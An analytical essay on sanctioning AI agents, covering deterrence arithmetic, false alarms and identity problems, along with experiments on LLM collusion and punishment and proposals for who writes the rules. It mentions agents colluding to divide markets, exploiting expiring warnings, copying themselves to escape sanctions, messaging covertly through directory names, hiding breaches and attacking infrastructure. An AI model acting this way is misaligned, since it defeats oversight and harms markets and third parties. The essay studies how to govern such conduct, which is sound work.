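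A ladder that starts with a warning fails the condition for a single breach, because a warning carries no penalty. Both this ladder and Harré's penalty, which grows with each breach, rely on agents looking ahead. Suppose the weather service fines an agent 40 for its first breach, 80 for its second and 120 for its third, and catches every breach. Only the first two breaches are profitable. Harré argues that an agent that plans ahead would avoid building up a record, and suggests gradually discounting old breaches so that an occasional mistake doesn't count forever.

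Agents can exploit a system that forgives past violations. If a warning expires after six rounds, an agent can break the rule, behave well until the warning expires, and break it again without ever paying a fine. Pierucci and colleagues list such "zero-cost cycles" among the loopholes that designers should test for.

### What false alarms cost

Detectors also accuse agents that have done nothing wrong. Let f be the probability that a compliant agent is sanctioned in a given round. Complying now has an expected cost of fS, while breaking the rule yields G − pS. Compliance pays when −fS ≥ G − pS, which rearranges to

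(p − f)S ≥ G.

If a rule-breaker is punished with probability p = 0.25 and a compliant agent with probability f = 0.05, the sanction S must be at least 500, instead of the 400 that would be enough if compliant agents were never punished. When S is 500, a compliant agent loses 25 a round on average, and so does a breaker, which gains 100 and loses 125. If f were as high as p, no sanction would work, because an agent's conduct would not affect its chance of punishment.

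A larger sanction can make up for a poor detector, but it also increases the loss to compliant agents who are sanctioned by mistake. When S is set at the minimum, the average loss to a compliant agent is G/(p/f − 1), which depends on the ratio of p to f. Suppose the enforcer loosens its thresholds so that it catches half of all breaches but also sanctions 20 per cent of compliant agents. The required sanction falls from 500 to about 333, but the average loss to a compliant agent rises from 25 to about 67.

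False alarms also matter more when most agents behave well. If 900 of 1,000 agents comply, an enforcer using the original detector sanctions 25 of the 100 rule-breakers and 45 of the 900 compliant agents, so nearly two-thirds of those it punishes are innocent. If a review overturned four out of five false alarms and no correct findings, it would reduce the 45 to 9. The required sanction would fall to about 417, and a compliant agent's average loss to about 4. An enforcer can compare these benefits of adjudication with the cost of the reviews.

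Pierucci and colleagues set their thresholds to keep false alarms low, accepting that the Oracle would miss some breaches in early rounds. Another option is to get better evidence from insiders. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* describes how the truck manufacturer MAN avoided a European fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel it belonged to. The paper suggests similar immunity for the first AI agent to report collusion and hand over its logs. But an agent may have learned to collude without representing its behavior as collusion, in which case it could not report it. Agents might also take turns colluding and reporting to collect the reward.

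### What an enforcer can take away

The same paper's three types of sanction (on reward, capability and participation) fail in different ways.

A reward sanction lowers an agent's score. If the agent is still learning, the penalty can cover the steps leading up to collusion as well as the final act. Chica and colleagues (2024) found that collusion among learning pricing agents fell almost to zero as such penalties grew. A platform can also reject a language model's output and make it try again, or lower its trust score so that it wins fewer valuable transactions. These penalties depend on the agent detecting them. A deployed language model usually doesn't update its weights after a fine, so it can respond only if the fine appears in its memory or prompt. The notices in the market experiment provide that information.

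Capability sanctions remove something the agent uses, such as a communication channel, shared memory or a software tool. They work even if the agent's score doesn't influence its behavior. However, an agent that has lost a tool may get another agent to use it on its behalf. Closing a channel may not stop communication either. The ExploitGym agents, for example, sent messages through directory names.

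Participation sanctions limit whom the agent can deal with. A sanctioned agent might be confined to low-value transactions, removed for a fixed period or barred permanently. These sanctions protect everyone else even if the agent learns nothing, but they work only if they still apply when the agent changes its name.

### Finding the responsible party

All three types require the enforcer to know who committed the breach, but three of the Oracle's four signals describe firms jointly. The enforcer can infer from high concentration in product A that firm 1 dominates the market, but not whether firm 1 drove firm 2 out or firm 2 chose to leave. In the run where one firm had paid $3,028.20, the notice listed the other firm as clear. That firm may have diversified while the fined one did not. Still, dividing a market normally takes two firms, and public sales figures can't show which of them started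 it.

Agents can behave alike without coordinating. If a storm is approaching, fifty agents may all request more weather data in the same minute because they have the same reason to. Agents built on the same model are especially likely to react alike. A detector for synchronised moves would flag the fifty requests, and the enforcer would need to know how independent agents behave in a storm before it could rule out coordination. For new uses of AI, that baseline may not exist yet.

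Once the enforcer has found the right agent, it still has to find the person or company behind it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) calls this the problem of "thin" identity, and uses "thick" identity for the problem of telling AI systems apart. The two problems are connected because an enforcer that confuses two agents may hold the wrong operator liable.

### Agents that can start again

Exclusion and reputation are weak deterrents when a new identity is cheap. If an operator can replace a sanctioned agent with a new one at a cost of c, no sanction on the agent alone can cost the operator more than c. In the example with false alarms, deterrence therefore requires c to be at least 500. An enforcer could demand a deposit of that size or put every new agent on probation, but honest newcomers would bear those burdens too.

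A sanctioning structure could also trace where agents come from. A company that creates a subsidiary must register it. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that an AI agent can create copies and sub-agents without registering them or recording the authority under which each one acts. The paper calls an agent and all those acting under authority derived from it a "collection". Sanctioning the whole collection would stop an agent from escaping a sanction by copying itself, but the enforcer would first need records of who created each agent.

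*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers ways to keep such records. A blockchain could permanently record who created each agent, or new agents could inherit the reputation of whoever made them. Identities could also be non-transferable, so that a sanctioned party couldn't buy one with no sanctions against it. The paper leaves open whether a sanctioned operator should be allowed to create new agents at all.

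Even with perfect records, a sanctioning body would still have to decide when a modified agent counts as a new one. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* gives the example of a developer that changes 1 per cent of a sanctioned model's parameters and releases it under a new version number. If any change clears the record, every operator can easily escape sanctions, but if no change does, a developer that has fixed a fault gets no credit for it.

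### Operators who can absorb the cost

Placing the sanction on the operator avoids much of this, since companies are harder to copy than agents. But the enforcer has to estimate the operator's gain and may guess too low. With the same detector, a fine of 500 deters a firm that gains 100 from each breach, but it takes a fine of 1,500 to deter one that gains 300. If the fine is only 500, the second firm will pay it when caught and carry on. Setting fines as a share of profit, as the market's manifest does, adjusts for some of this difference. However large the fine, an operator with only 200 in the bank can't lose more than 200.

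A firm can pass a fine on to its customers. Competition authorities partly address this by punishing individuals, including with bans that an executive can't pass on. After two Australian waste companies agreed to raise prices, a court fined one AU$30 million and the other AU$3.5 million. It also fined their former chief executives personally and banned them from managing companies for five years. For AI agents, someone would need to be clearly responsible for the agent before a breach occurs, or there would be no obvious person to ban.

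### Harm that comes before the sanction

The deterrence condition compares the sanction with the breaker's gain and leaves out the harm to others. This is fine as long as deterrence works, but when it fails, a sanction large enough to cancel a gain of 100 may be trivial next to the damage. Speed makes this worse, because agents can finish before anyone detects the violation. In the Hugging Face attack, many of the agents had stopped running about a week before OpenAI detected what they had done, so it was too late to suspend them. Sub-agents, which often exist for just one task, also have little to lose from a future penalty.

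An enforcer can block an act instead of punishing it afterwards, which works even for an agent that sanctions don't deter. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes a check at the point where an agent is about to do something irreversible. The agent can plan however it likes, but it has to find out what the check requires and assemble the evidence before it can proceed. For example, a payment system might block a transfer until the agent supplies an approved invoice.

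Prior checks work only if somebody has identified the dangerous acts beforehand. They may also miss harms that build up from many small acts. When fifty agents send 25 requests each, for example, every request looks acceptable on its own. Sanctions and limits on total use are better suited to that problem, but prior checks are better for a single act that nobody can undo.

### Can you check the institution just once?

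Pierucci and colleagues argue that institutions have a decisive advantage over direct verification as the number of agents grows. Verifying N agents directly requires checking each one and each pair, since two agents that are safe alone may be unsafe together. There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which is 1,225 for 50 agents and 499,500 for 1,000. They say an institution needs to be verified only once. After that, the work grows in proportion to N, because the enforcer only has to track each agent's standing.

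In *Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn*, Osmond (2026) calls this advantage decisive for markets with thousands of trading agents, but doesn't test the claim. Pierucci and colleagues used two firms in their experiment and list larger groups as future work.

Direct verification could take less work than the argument implies, but it could also be less adequate. If 1,000 agents run on three models, a tester might start with six pairings of models instead of 499,500 pairings of agents, although differences in prompts and tools would add more. But checking pairs would never reveal that fifty agents together overload the weather service.

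The more serious problem is the claim that one verification is enough, which requires three things: the standings cover the relevant kinds of behaviour, moves happen reliably when their triggers occur, and sanctions are large enough to outweigh the gain from a breach. Pierucci and colleagues call these properties of the graph itself, but the last depends on the gain (G), the chance of detection (p) and the false alarm rate (f), which can all change with the population. Suppose G is 100 and an enforcer can audit 250 agents a round. With 1,000 agents, p is 0.25 and the sanction must be at least 400, ignoring false alarms. With 4,000 agents, p falls to about 0.06 and it must be at least 1,600. The enforcer could hire more auditors, but its manifest would be out of date until it did.

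A threshold's meaning can also change with the number of firms. The market's concentration limit of 0.65 makes sense for two firms, where an equal split gives 0.5, but with ten firms an equal split gives 0.1. If two of the ten shut out the other eight and divided the product equally, concentration would be 0.5, and they would pass the test for returning to good standing.

The work of monitoring doesn't always grow in proportion to N either. An overall measure such as concentration takes little computation, but it doesn't identify the colluders. To identify them, the enforcer may have to compare agents in pairs, which brings back the quadratic growth that the institution was supposed to avoid. The number of false alarms also grows with the number of pairs. If each comparison has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly flagging a pair, 50 independent agents would produce about 61 false alarms a round,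 and 1,000 would produce about 25,000.

Agents may also learn to stay just below the thresholds, a risk Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge. Their own method shows why a detector needs retesting. They chose their parameters by trying candidate institutions on one family of models and then rechecking the best ones on another.

Some properties depend only on the text of the manifest, so an auditor can verify them once for any number of agents. These include whether every penalty leaves the agent a way to regain good standing and whether an agent can be penalised without a warning first. Detection rates, false alarms and the gains from a breach also depend on the agents, so the enforcer has to measure them again as agents join, leave or change their behaviour.

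## Whether AI agents respond to sanctions

A sanction can only deter an agent that takes it into account. Researchers have used two main kinds of game to test whether language models do this. In a simulated market, a program fined firms for colluding, and collusion fell sharply. In public goods games, agents could punish each other, and punishment raised cooperation much less than it does among people.

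### Fines in a simulated market

*Institutional AI: Governing LLM Collusion in Multi-Agent Cournot Markets via Public Governance Graphs* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compares three regimes in the market described above, in which two firms make the same two products. In the first, the models were instructed to maximise their firm's long-run profit and had no rules. In the second, the prompt also prohibited collusion, but nobody enforced the prohibition. In the third, the Oracle and the Controller enforced the governance graph with warnings, fines and suspensions.

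The three models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each played against a copy of itself and against the other two, which gives six pairings. Each pairing played 15 runs under each regime, or 90 runs per regime in total.

Each run received a collusion tier from 0 to 4, based on how far specialisation and concentration exceeded a competitive benchmark, the Nash equilibrium of the market. A run is in tier 4, "severe", if specialisation is more than 2.5 times its benchmark level, concentration is more than 1.8 times its benchmark level, or both exceed somewhat lower limits.

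| | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tier, all runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Severe (tier 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe (tier 3 or 4) | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Mean tier, GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Mean tier, Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Mean tier, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| Mean tier, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
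| Mean tier, Gemini and Grok | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Mean tier, Grok and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |

The enforced sanctions lowered the mean tier in all six pairings. The written prohibition had almost no effect on average, although the tier fell for Grok-4 Fast and rose for GPT-5 Mini. Each figure is based on only 15 runs, so either change could be due to chance.

All 90 runs come from the same three models, so they are not independent tests. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore also ran a test that counts each pairing once. It gave a p-value of about 0.03, the lowest possible with six pairings, so chance is unlikely to explain the result for these models in this market.

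### What the collusion score measures

The Oracle opens cases when it detects high concentration or specialisation, and the collusion tier is calculated from the same two measures. A firm could therefore improve its score by changing those measures, whether or not customers benefited.

We can check how much this matters with the demand and costs from Lin and colleagues' earlier experiment, which this one set out to replicate. Each firm can make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and each product's price starts at $100 and falls by 50 cents for every unit on the market. At the competitive benchmark, each firm makes about 47 units of its lower-cost product and 27 of the other. Both products sell for about $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round.

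Now suppose the firms divide the market, with each making 80 units of its cheaper product and 5 of the other. This counts as severe collusion, because specialisation is more than three times the benchmark. But there are now 85 units of each product on the market, compared with 73 at the benchmark, so the price falls to $57.50. Each firm earns about $1,438, slightly less than it would by competing. In an effective cartel, each firm would make only 60 units, all of its cheaper product, sell them at $70 and earn $1,800.

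A severe tier therefore doesn't establish that anyone was overcharged, and a fine that moved firms from the 80-to-5 split to the benchmark would raise prices. Total profits fell by 16 per cent under enforced sanctions, from about $79,800 a run to $66,800, but the lower figure reflects the fines as well as any change in competition, so it doesn't show whether competition increased. The price that customers paid would have been a better test, since the detector didn't monitor it.

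The example also affects what we can learn from the experiment about deterrence. To deter a breach, a sanction has to outweigh the gain from it, and firms that divide the market this way gain nothing over the benchmark. Fines might work less well against agents that had found the $1,800 cartel.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also chose the sanctions for this market by testing candidate schemes and dropping those that failed to reduce severe collusion. They then fixed the scheme and collected new runs for the reported results, so those results don't simply reflect luck in the trials. But they still compared a scheme chosen because it worked in this market with a single fixed wording of the prohibition. An enforcer in an unfamiliar market might not be able to run trials first.

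### Being told and being fined

The firms under enforced sanctions also got much more information than the others. Before every round, they received notices about their own standing, their rival's standing and what the regulator was monitoring. Firms under review or penalty also got advice, which began "Diversify across commodities". The written prohibition banned market division too, but firms under it got no feedback on what they had done.

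The improvement could therefore have come from the fines, the feedback, the advice or some combination. Separating them would require one regime with notices but no fines and another with fines but no notices, and the reported results include neither. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues mention further tests that varied how prominent the fines were, but don't give the results.

The firm's reason for diversifying affects how easily its operator could stop it from complying. If it diversified because a notice advised it to, it was following an instruction, and the operator could tell it to ignore such notices. The operator would find it harder to persuade a firm not to comply if the firm was protecting its profit, and would have less reason to try.

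The enforcement records suggest that the threat of sanctions alone did not fully deter the firms. Over the 90 runs, the Controller issued 303 warnings, imposed 427 fines and suspended firms 12 times. It took at least one action in 81 runs, and the first sanction in those runs took effect around the fifth round on average. The firms seem to have changed their behavior after the Controller acted against them, although some of these cases may have been false alarms.

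### How people respond to punishment by their peers

The other experiments use the public goods game, a social dilemma that economists have studied with people for decades. In a common version, each of four players receives 20 tokens a round and decides how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot gives each player 0.4 tokens. A contributed token is worth 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the player who gave it, so a player ends up with 0.6 more by keeping a token than by contributing it.

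Without punishment, people typically start by giving about half their tokens and give less as the game goes on. In the punishment version, players see what the others gave and can then pay one token to take three from someone else. The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter found that people use this option even though it costs them money, and that it sustains cooperation. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) gives a benchmark, based on Fehr and Gächter (2002) and Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in which people contributed an average of 3.0 tokens in the final round without punishment and 15.2 with it.

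Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) let people choose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that didn't. Many initially preferred the group without sanctions but switched as the game went on. *Corrupted by Reasoning* reports that 92.9 per cent chose the sanctioning group in the final rounds, and that contributions averaged 18.3 of 20 tokens. Members could also reward each other, but they punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded.

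### Models that choose a sanctioning group

*Corrupted by Reasoning* gave language models the same choice. Seven copies of a model played for 15 rounds, and in each round every copy picked a group and decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Members of the sanctioning group could also reward or punish each other, and each token they spent gave another member one token or took away three. Each agent would earn 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed.

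The experiment compared conventional models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

| | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose sanctioning group | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Gürerk and colleagues) | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 |
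| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

The first four models are conventional and the rest are reasoning models. Llama-3.3-70B contributed as much as people did and joined the sanctioning group almost every time. But it gave about 17 rewards for every punishment, and GPT-4o gave only rewards. Fear of punishment may have had little to do with why these two models cooperated.

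Llama's contributions barely changed when punishment became weaker or more expensive, which supports this reading. Its average contribution went from 18.7 to 18.8 when each punishment token took away one token instead of three, and it was 18.5 when a punishment cost the punisher three tokens instead of one. These were single runs, but an agent that contributed out of fear should have given less in both cases.

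The reasoning models cooperated less overall, and o1-mini contributed a quarter of its tokens or fewer in 69 per cent of cases. One copy explained that its group could not enforce cooperation, so contributing nothing would earn it the most. This reasoning was sound, but the copy had chosen to join that group. Agents that avoid an enforcer provide no evidence of how they would behave under one, and an institution that agents can leave at will may lose those that most need sanctions.

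In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, o3-mini's contributions rose from 9.3 tokens at the low reasoning setting to 12.6 at the high one, although the high setting had only one run. This result points against the title's suggestion that reasoning makes models selfish. Groups can also lose more through enforcement than they gain from it. At the high setting, o3-mini contributed more than at the other two but earned only 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. At the medium setting, every copy joined the sanctioning group in every round, and contributions stayed at around half.

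These results don't measure the effect of sanctions directly. The models could always choose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that didn't, so we don't know how much Llama or GPT-4o would have contributed if neither group had allowed them.

### Punishment without a gain in cooperation

Teo had four copies of a model play ten rounds of the standard game, once with a punishment stage and once without. Teo used Qwen 2.5 models, which anyone can download, in six sizes from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The table gives the average contribution in the final round.

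| Model size (parameters) | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 |
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 |
| 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 |
| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 |
| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 |
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | +12.2 |

Punishment increased people's contributions by about 12 tokens but slightly reduced the models' contributions at every model size. This may be partly because the models punished the wrong agents. At 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, agents that contributed more also received more punishment. Some people also punish high contributors, and Herrmann and colleagues found that how often they do so varies between societies. Among people, this can be revenge by free-riders whom cooperators have punished, but Teo found almost no link between the punishment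 an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next.

Punishment of this kind can't deter free-riding, because it falls more heavily on agents that contribute more. But bad targeting doesn't fully explain the failure, since the largest model punished low contributors more, as an enforcer should, and its contributions still didn't rise.

A simpler explanation is that the agents may not have known they could be punished. The prompts that Teo reprints for the contribution decision describe the pot, the other players' past contributions and the agent's own earnings, but punishment is mentioned only in the separate prompt for the punishment stage. An agent deciding how much to contribute could at most have noticed that it had earned less than expected. People in the original experiments knew that others could punish them.

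Teo also tested whether the name of the sanction mattered. Agents could assign "punishment", "deduction", "fee" or "points", all at the same price and with the same effect. No label consistently produced higher contributions across model sizes, and Teo concludes that the cost of the sanctions, not the connotations of the word, reduced cooperation. The evidence for this is weak. At 14 billion parameters, final contributions ranged from 5.9 tokens under "points" to 10.7 under "punishment", a difference more than twice as large as the effect of adding the punishment stage, so either wording matters or the results are noisy. And if the agents saw the label only when they were handing out sanctions, the test can't show whether a harsher word would have made them contribute more.

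The program that recorded the agents' replies also could not read some of them and counted those as no punishment, so the real amount of punishment was probably higher than recorded.

These models may also have been poor subjects for any test of deterrence, because they hardly changed their behavior during a game and so might not react to a fine either. People's contributions in the version without punishment fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' stayed flat or rose on average. Even when told in the prompt that a round was the last, the largest model contributed its usual amount in all but one setting.

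### When the penalty is larger

In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues varied the size of the penalty in a different game. Groups of four agents ate together and split the bill equally, so an agent that ordered the expensive meal passed most of the extra cost to the others. Agents could punish those that ordered it. The penalty was three times what the punisher paid in one version and six times in another. In a third, the model, Llama-3-70B, set both amounts.

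When the model set the amounts, a strategy called "reluctant cooperator" took over the population of eight agents. With a penalty of three or six times the cost, strategies that punished free-riders took over instead. The experimenters had built in most of this response, so the result is weak evidence that agents respond to larger sanctions.

Each agent's prompt assigned it a strategy. A reluctant cooperator, for example, was told to order the expensive meal until someone punished it and to cooperate after that. The agents followed these instructions correctly every time. This shows that the model could understand a strategy, but it doesn't show that punishment would have changed the model's choices without an assigned strategy.

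Agents also didn't choose when to change strategy. After each meal, a formula compared an agent's payoff with that of a randomly selected agent and gave the probability of copying that agent's strategy:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−(other agent's payoff − own payoff)))

An agent has a 50 per cent chance of switching to another agent's strategy if their payoffs are equal, and an 88 per cent chance if the other agent's payoff is 2 higher. Larger penalties for free-riders therefore make free-riding spread less, whatever a language model would have decided. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues also ran only six simulations, one for each combination of penalty and starting population, and call the findings preliminary.

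In the version without fixed amounts, the model apparently chose penalties too small to make free-riding unprofitable. If that holds more widely, an institution shouldn't let AI agents decide how large their sanctions are.

### Why the results disagree

The experiments don't show that central enforcement works on AI agents and peer punishment doesn't, because they differ in several other ways that could produce the same pattern. The Controller fined firms according to published rules, and because it is a program, the cost of punishing did not affect its decisions. The agents in the public goods games rewarded free-riders' neighbours, held back or punished contributors. Traulsen and colleagues found that people can prefer central enforcement too.

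The two experiments gave agents different information. The firms in the market read about their sanctions before every round, while Teo's agents seem to have chosen their contributions without hearing about punishment. Neither experiment separates the effect of a sanction from the effect of knowing about it.

The studies also differed in whether they gave agents a goal. The market prompt told each model to maximise long-run profit, so a fine was relevant to its task. *Corrupted by Reasoning* deliberately gave agents no goal, as did the neutral prompts in Teo's punishment experiment. Teo also wrote a competitive prompt that told agents to maximise their own earnings, but the reported effect of punishment comes from the neutral prompts. An agent with no instruction to value tokens may have no reason to avoid losing them.

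Complying also cost less in the market than in the token games. A firm would have lost nothing by leaving the 80-to-5 split for the benchmark, at least if its rival did the same. By contrast, an agent that contributed all 20 tokens gave up 12 in Teo's game and about 15 in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, where seven agents shared the pot.

The size of the penalty probably explains less. In Teo's game, four punishment points would have taken back the 12 tokens that a complete free-rider gained, and each of the other three agents could assign up to ten points. The agents had the means to deter free-riding, so deterrence depended on whether they punished the right targets and whether the targets knew.

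Finally, no model appeared in more than one of these experiments, so we can't rule out that the market models were simply more responsive. The best test would run the same models in the same game under both kinds of enforcement and vary what the agents know. Two studies from summer 2026 have designs that cover part of this. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) sets up a simulated marketplace where agents can pay to punish defectors in one condition, and an adapted version of the Oracle and the Controller enforces the rules in another. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) adds managers and elections to the public goods game and lets experimenters vary how transparent punishment is.

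The models in the market, public goods and restaurant experiments are well behind the frontier of late 2026. Newer ones may be more sensitive to incentives. Teo cites Affonso (2026), a benchmark of 25 models in which capable models stopped cooperating in the last round of a game, as players who reason ahead would. Agents like these should respond more to a fine they expect to pay, but they should also be better at noticing when nobody is monitoring them.

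AI agents may also respond to sanctions by hiding the breach, as some of the ExploitGym agents did. The firms in the simulated market couldn't do this, because the Oracle read their quantities directly from the market. Its fines could change what the firms produced, but the experiment couldn't test whether the firms would have tampered with the evidence given the chance.

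## Who writes the rules and who may change them

In the simulated market, the researchers decided that a fined firm would get no relief until concentration fell to 0.65, and the firms had no say in that limit. Publishing a rule set settles how an enforcer judges agents, but not who writes the rules, who can amend them and how quickly, or who can suspend a rule in an emergency. In Ostrom's scheme, these questions belong to the collective-choice and constitutional levels.

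Whoever sets a threshold decides which mistakes to tolerate. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes a Chinese standard for generative AI services. Developers must keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. A government-authorised standards body chose both percentages, and so decided how often a model may refuse harmless questions.

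### Developers and platforms

A developer can write rules for its own agents, and a platform can write them for every agent that uses it. The best argument for leaving the job to developers is their access to their own systems. In *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, Sawaf (2026) accepts that serious oversight has to reach the processes inside a system that produce harm, and that only the company providing the system can reach them. Regulators depend largely on what the company reports. A developer can also change its rules quickly, because it needs nobody else's consent.

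The main weakness of self-governance is that companies can change their own rules. Anthropic, for example, could drop its pledge to pause development by rewriting its own policy. Sawaf compares self-governance to a soccer team officiating its own match and argues that it isn't governance at all.

This goes too far if it means a developer's own rules achieve nothing. OpenAI designed the system prompt and supporting software of its public product, and these could make its models far less likely to compromise infrastructure. But the comparison explains why a developer shouldn't decide whether it has broken its own rules. Sawaf would give that decision to a separate layer, which would watch the system as it runs but sit outside it, and whose judgments outsiders could inspect. Auditors and bank supervisors already look inside the firms they oversee.

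A platform is in a better position than a developer to write the rules because it mostly judges other firms' agents. It loses that advantage if it runs its own agents. It may also favor rules that attract business over rules that protect outsiders.

### Industry bodies

Companies can also write rules together through a standards organisation such as ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. This works well when the problem is technical and everyone wants the same result. In 1836, for example, the private Franklin Institute developed safety standards for steam boilers, which had been exploding on riverboats. Hadfield and Clark see little need for democratic oversight in such cases, because everyone wants boilers to be safe.

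Rules for AI often involve disputes about values, such as what counts as discrimination. When governments leave these choices to private bodies that don't answer to the public, the result is what Hadfield and Clark call a "democratic deficit". Most of the experts on ISO's technical committees work for companies that will adopt the standards. The public can't freely read the results either. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for 14 AI standards, under a licence that prohibited sharing them. (In March 2024 the European Court of Justice ruled that standards cited in EU law must be free to read.)

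Industry standards may also lack the technical detail that governments hoped they would supply. Under ISO's standard for managing AI systems, a business sets its own objectives, such as fairness, and assesses its impact against them. The standard doesn't specify how to measure fairness or how much unfairness is acceptable.

An industry body could sensibly define the format of a warning notice for AI agents. It may be less suited to deciding how many honest agents an enforcer is allowed to suspend wrongly, because the people harmed by wrongful suspensions might have no representative on the committee.

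### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark propose dividing the work between governments and private regulators:

1. The government sets the outcomes it wants. An outcome can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety.
2. Private regulators, which can be businesses or non-profits, apply for licences. To get one, a regulator has to show that its methods achieve the required outcomes.
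3. The government requires firms to buy regulation from a licensed regulator. Each firm chooses its regulator and can later switch.
4. The regulator writes detailed requirements, monitors its clients and penalises breaches. Its authority comes from its contract with the firm and from the government's authorisation.
5. The government audits the results. It can suspend a regulator's licence, attach conditions to it or revoke it.

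Regulators are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency, while the licence requires the same outcomes from all of them. The government keeps control of the goals, and private firms have a reason to invest in better ways of reaching them.

Hadfield and Clark apply the scheme to the risk that someone uses an advanced AI model to make biological weapons. The government would set a date by which developers must hire a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses. Because nobody yet knows how to express the required outcome as a number, an expert group would begin by judging whether a company's tests justify "high confidence" that the model doesn't help people make such weapons. The group could add specific measures as it learned more.

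Letting licensed regulators compete for AI firms' business has several weak points. If only two or three firms build a certain kind of AI, they may not provide enough business to support competing regulators. Regulators also have a reason to please the firms that pay them, which creates a risk of capture. And the government still needs experts who can tell whether a regulator is doing its job, and must be willing to revoke the licence of one that isn't.

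Regulatory markets also have trouble with harms that many agents cause together. Suppose the fifty agents that overload the weather service are split evenly between two regulators. Each regulator sees 25 agents each sending 25 requests a minute, a total of 625, well below the service's capacity of 1,000. Hadfield and Clark suggest that governments could assess how much each regulator contributes to traffic congestion, but here neither regulator's clients would cause congestion alone. The government would have to set a limit for the whole service and divide it between the regulators, so it would be writing the most important rule itself.

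### Private governance that firms can decline

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a system that draws heavily on regulatory markets but makes participation voluntary. A government commission would license private bodies, which would write safety and security standards and audit each participating developer once a year. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing its models, but would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.

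The protection doesn't cover harm from a company's own use of its models. Ball gives the example of a model that escapes from an internal environment and harms outsiders. A developer in OpenAI's position after the Hugging Face attack could therefore probably still be sued.

Ball's proposal would give private bodies more control over the rules than Hadfield and Clark's scheme, where the government specifies outcomes from the start. The commission would focus on whether an applicant is technically able to carry out its certifications. Legislators could set measurable targets later, once they had data on actual harms. To prevent mission creep and political interference, the commission would not have broad power to make rules.

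This leaves the commission with few ways to correct a single bad standard. Its main power is to revoke the private body's licence, which removes the legal protection from every developer that the body certified. Ball intends this to stop developers from choosing the most lenient regulator, since each developer's protection would depend on the conduct of the others. But a careful developer can then lose its protection because of a careless one, and a commission might hesitate to revoke a licence over one faulty threshold.

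Voluntary participation is a useful test of the private bodies, because developers will leave if the rules burden them more than the protection helps them. It also lets the least careful developers stay out. When language models could choose whether to join a group that allowed sanctions, o1-mini usually stayed out. Ball answers that developers who don't join remain subject to ordinary liability.

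### A state agency

A state agency can bind firms that would never join a voluntary scheme, and it can set one limit for a whole service. It also answers, at least indirectly, to elected politicians. Its main weakness is that it struggles to keep up with the technology. Ball notes that several laws and proposals used fixed technical thresholds to define which AI models to regulate. Many of these thresholds predated reasoning models and would have missed them, even though they were among the most advanced models.

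Rules can be amended quickly. China soon turned its general requirements for generative AI into numerical tests, which Hadfield and Clark attribute partly to a one-party state's ability to intervene directly in companies. Democratic procedures take longer partly because they give people time to object. Putting the goal in law and leaving the threshold to a regulation can save time, because an agency can revise the regulation more easily, but it also gives the agency more power to change the rule without a vote.

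### Several authorities at once

Polycentric governance divides authority among several centres. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a version with four actors: people, the state, enterprises and AI systems. It counts AI systems as an actor, though not as persons, because some of them already make consequential decisions and affect how the other three behave.

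Each actor can limit the others. The state can ban an AI system, the enterprise that owns it can restrict its capabilities, and people can refuse to use it. Enterprises also lobby the state, while voters can replace the government. Policymakers can use the framework to track where power is building up and strengthen any check that has become too weak.

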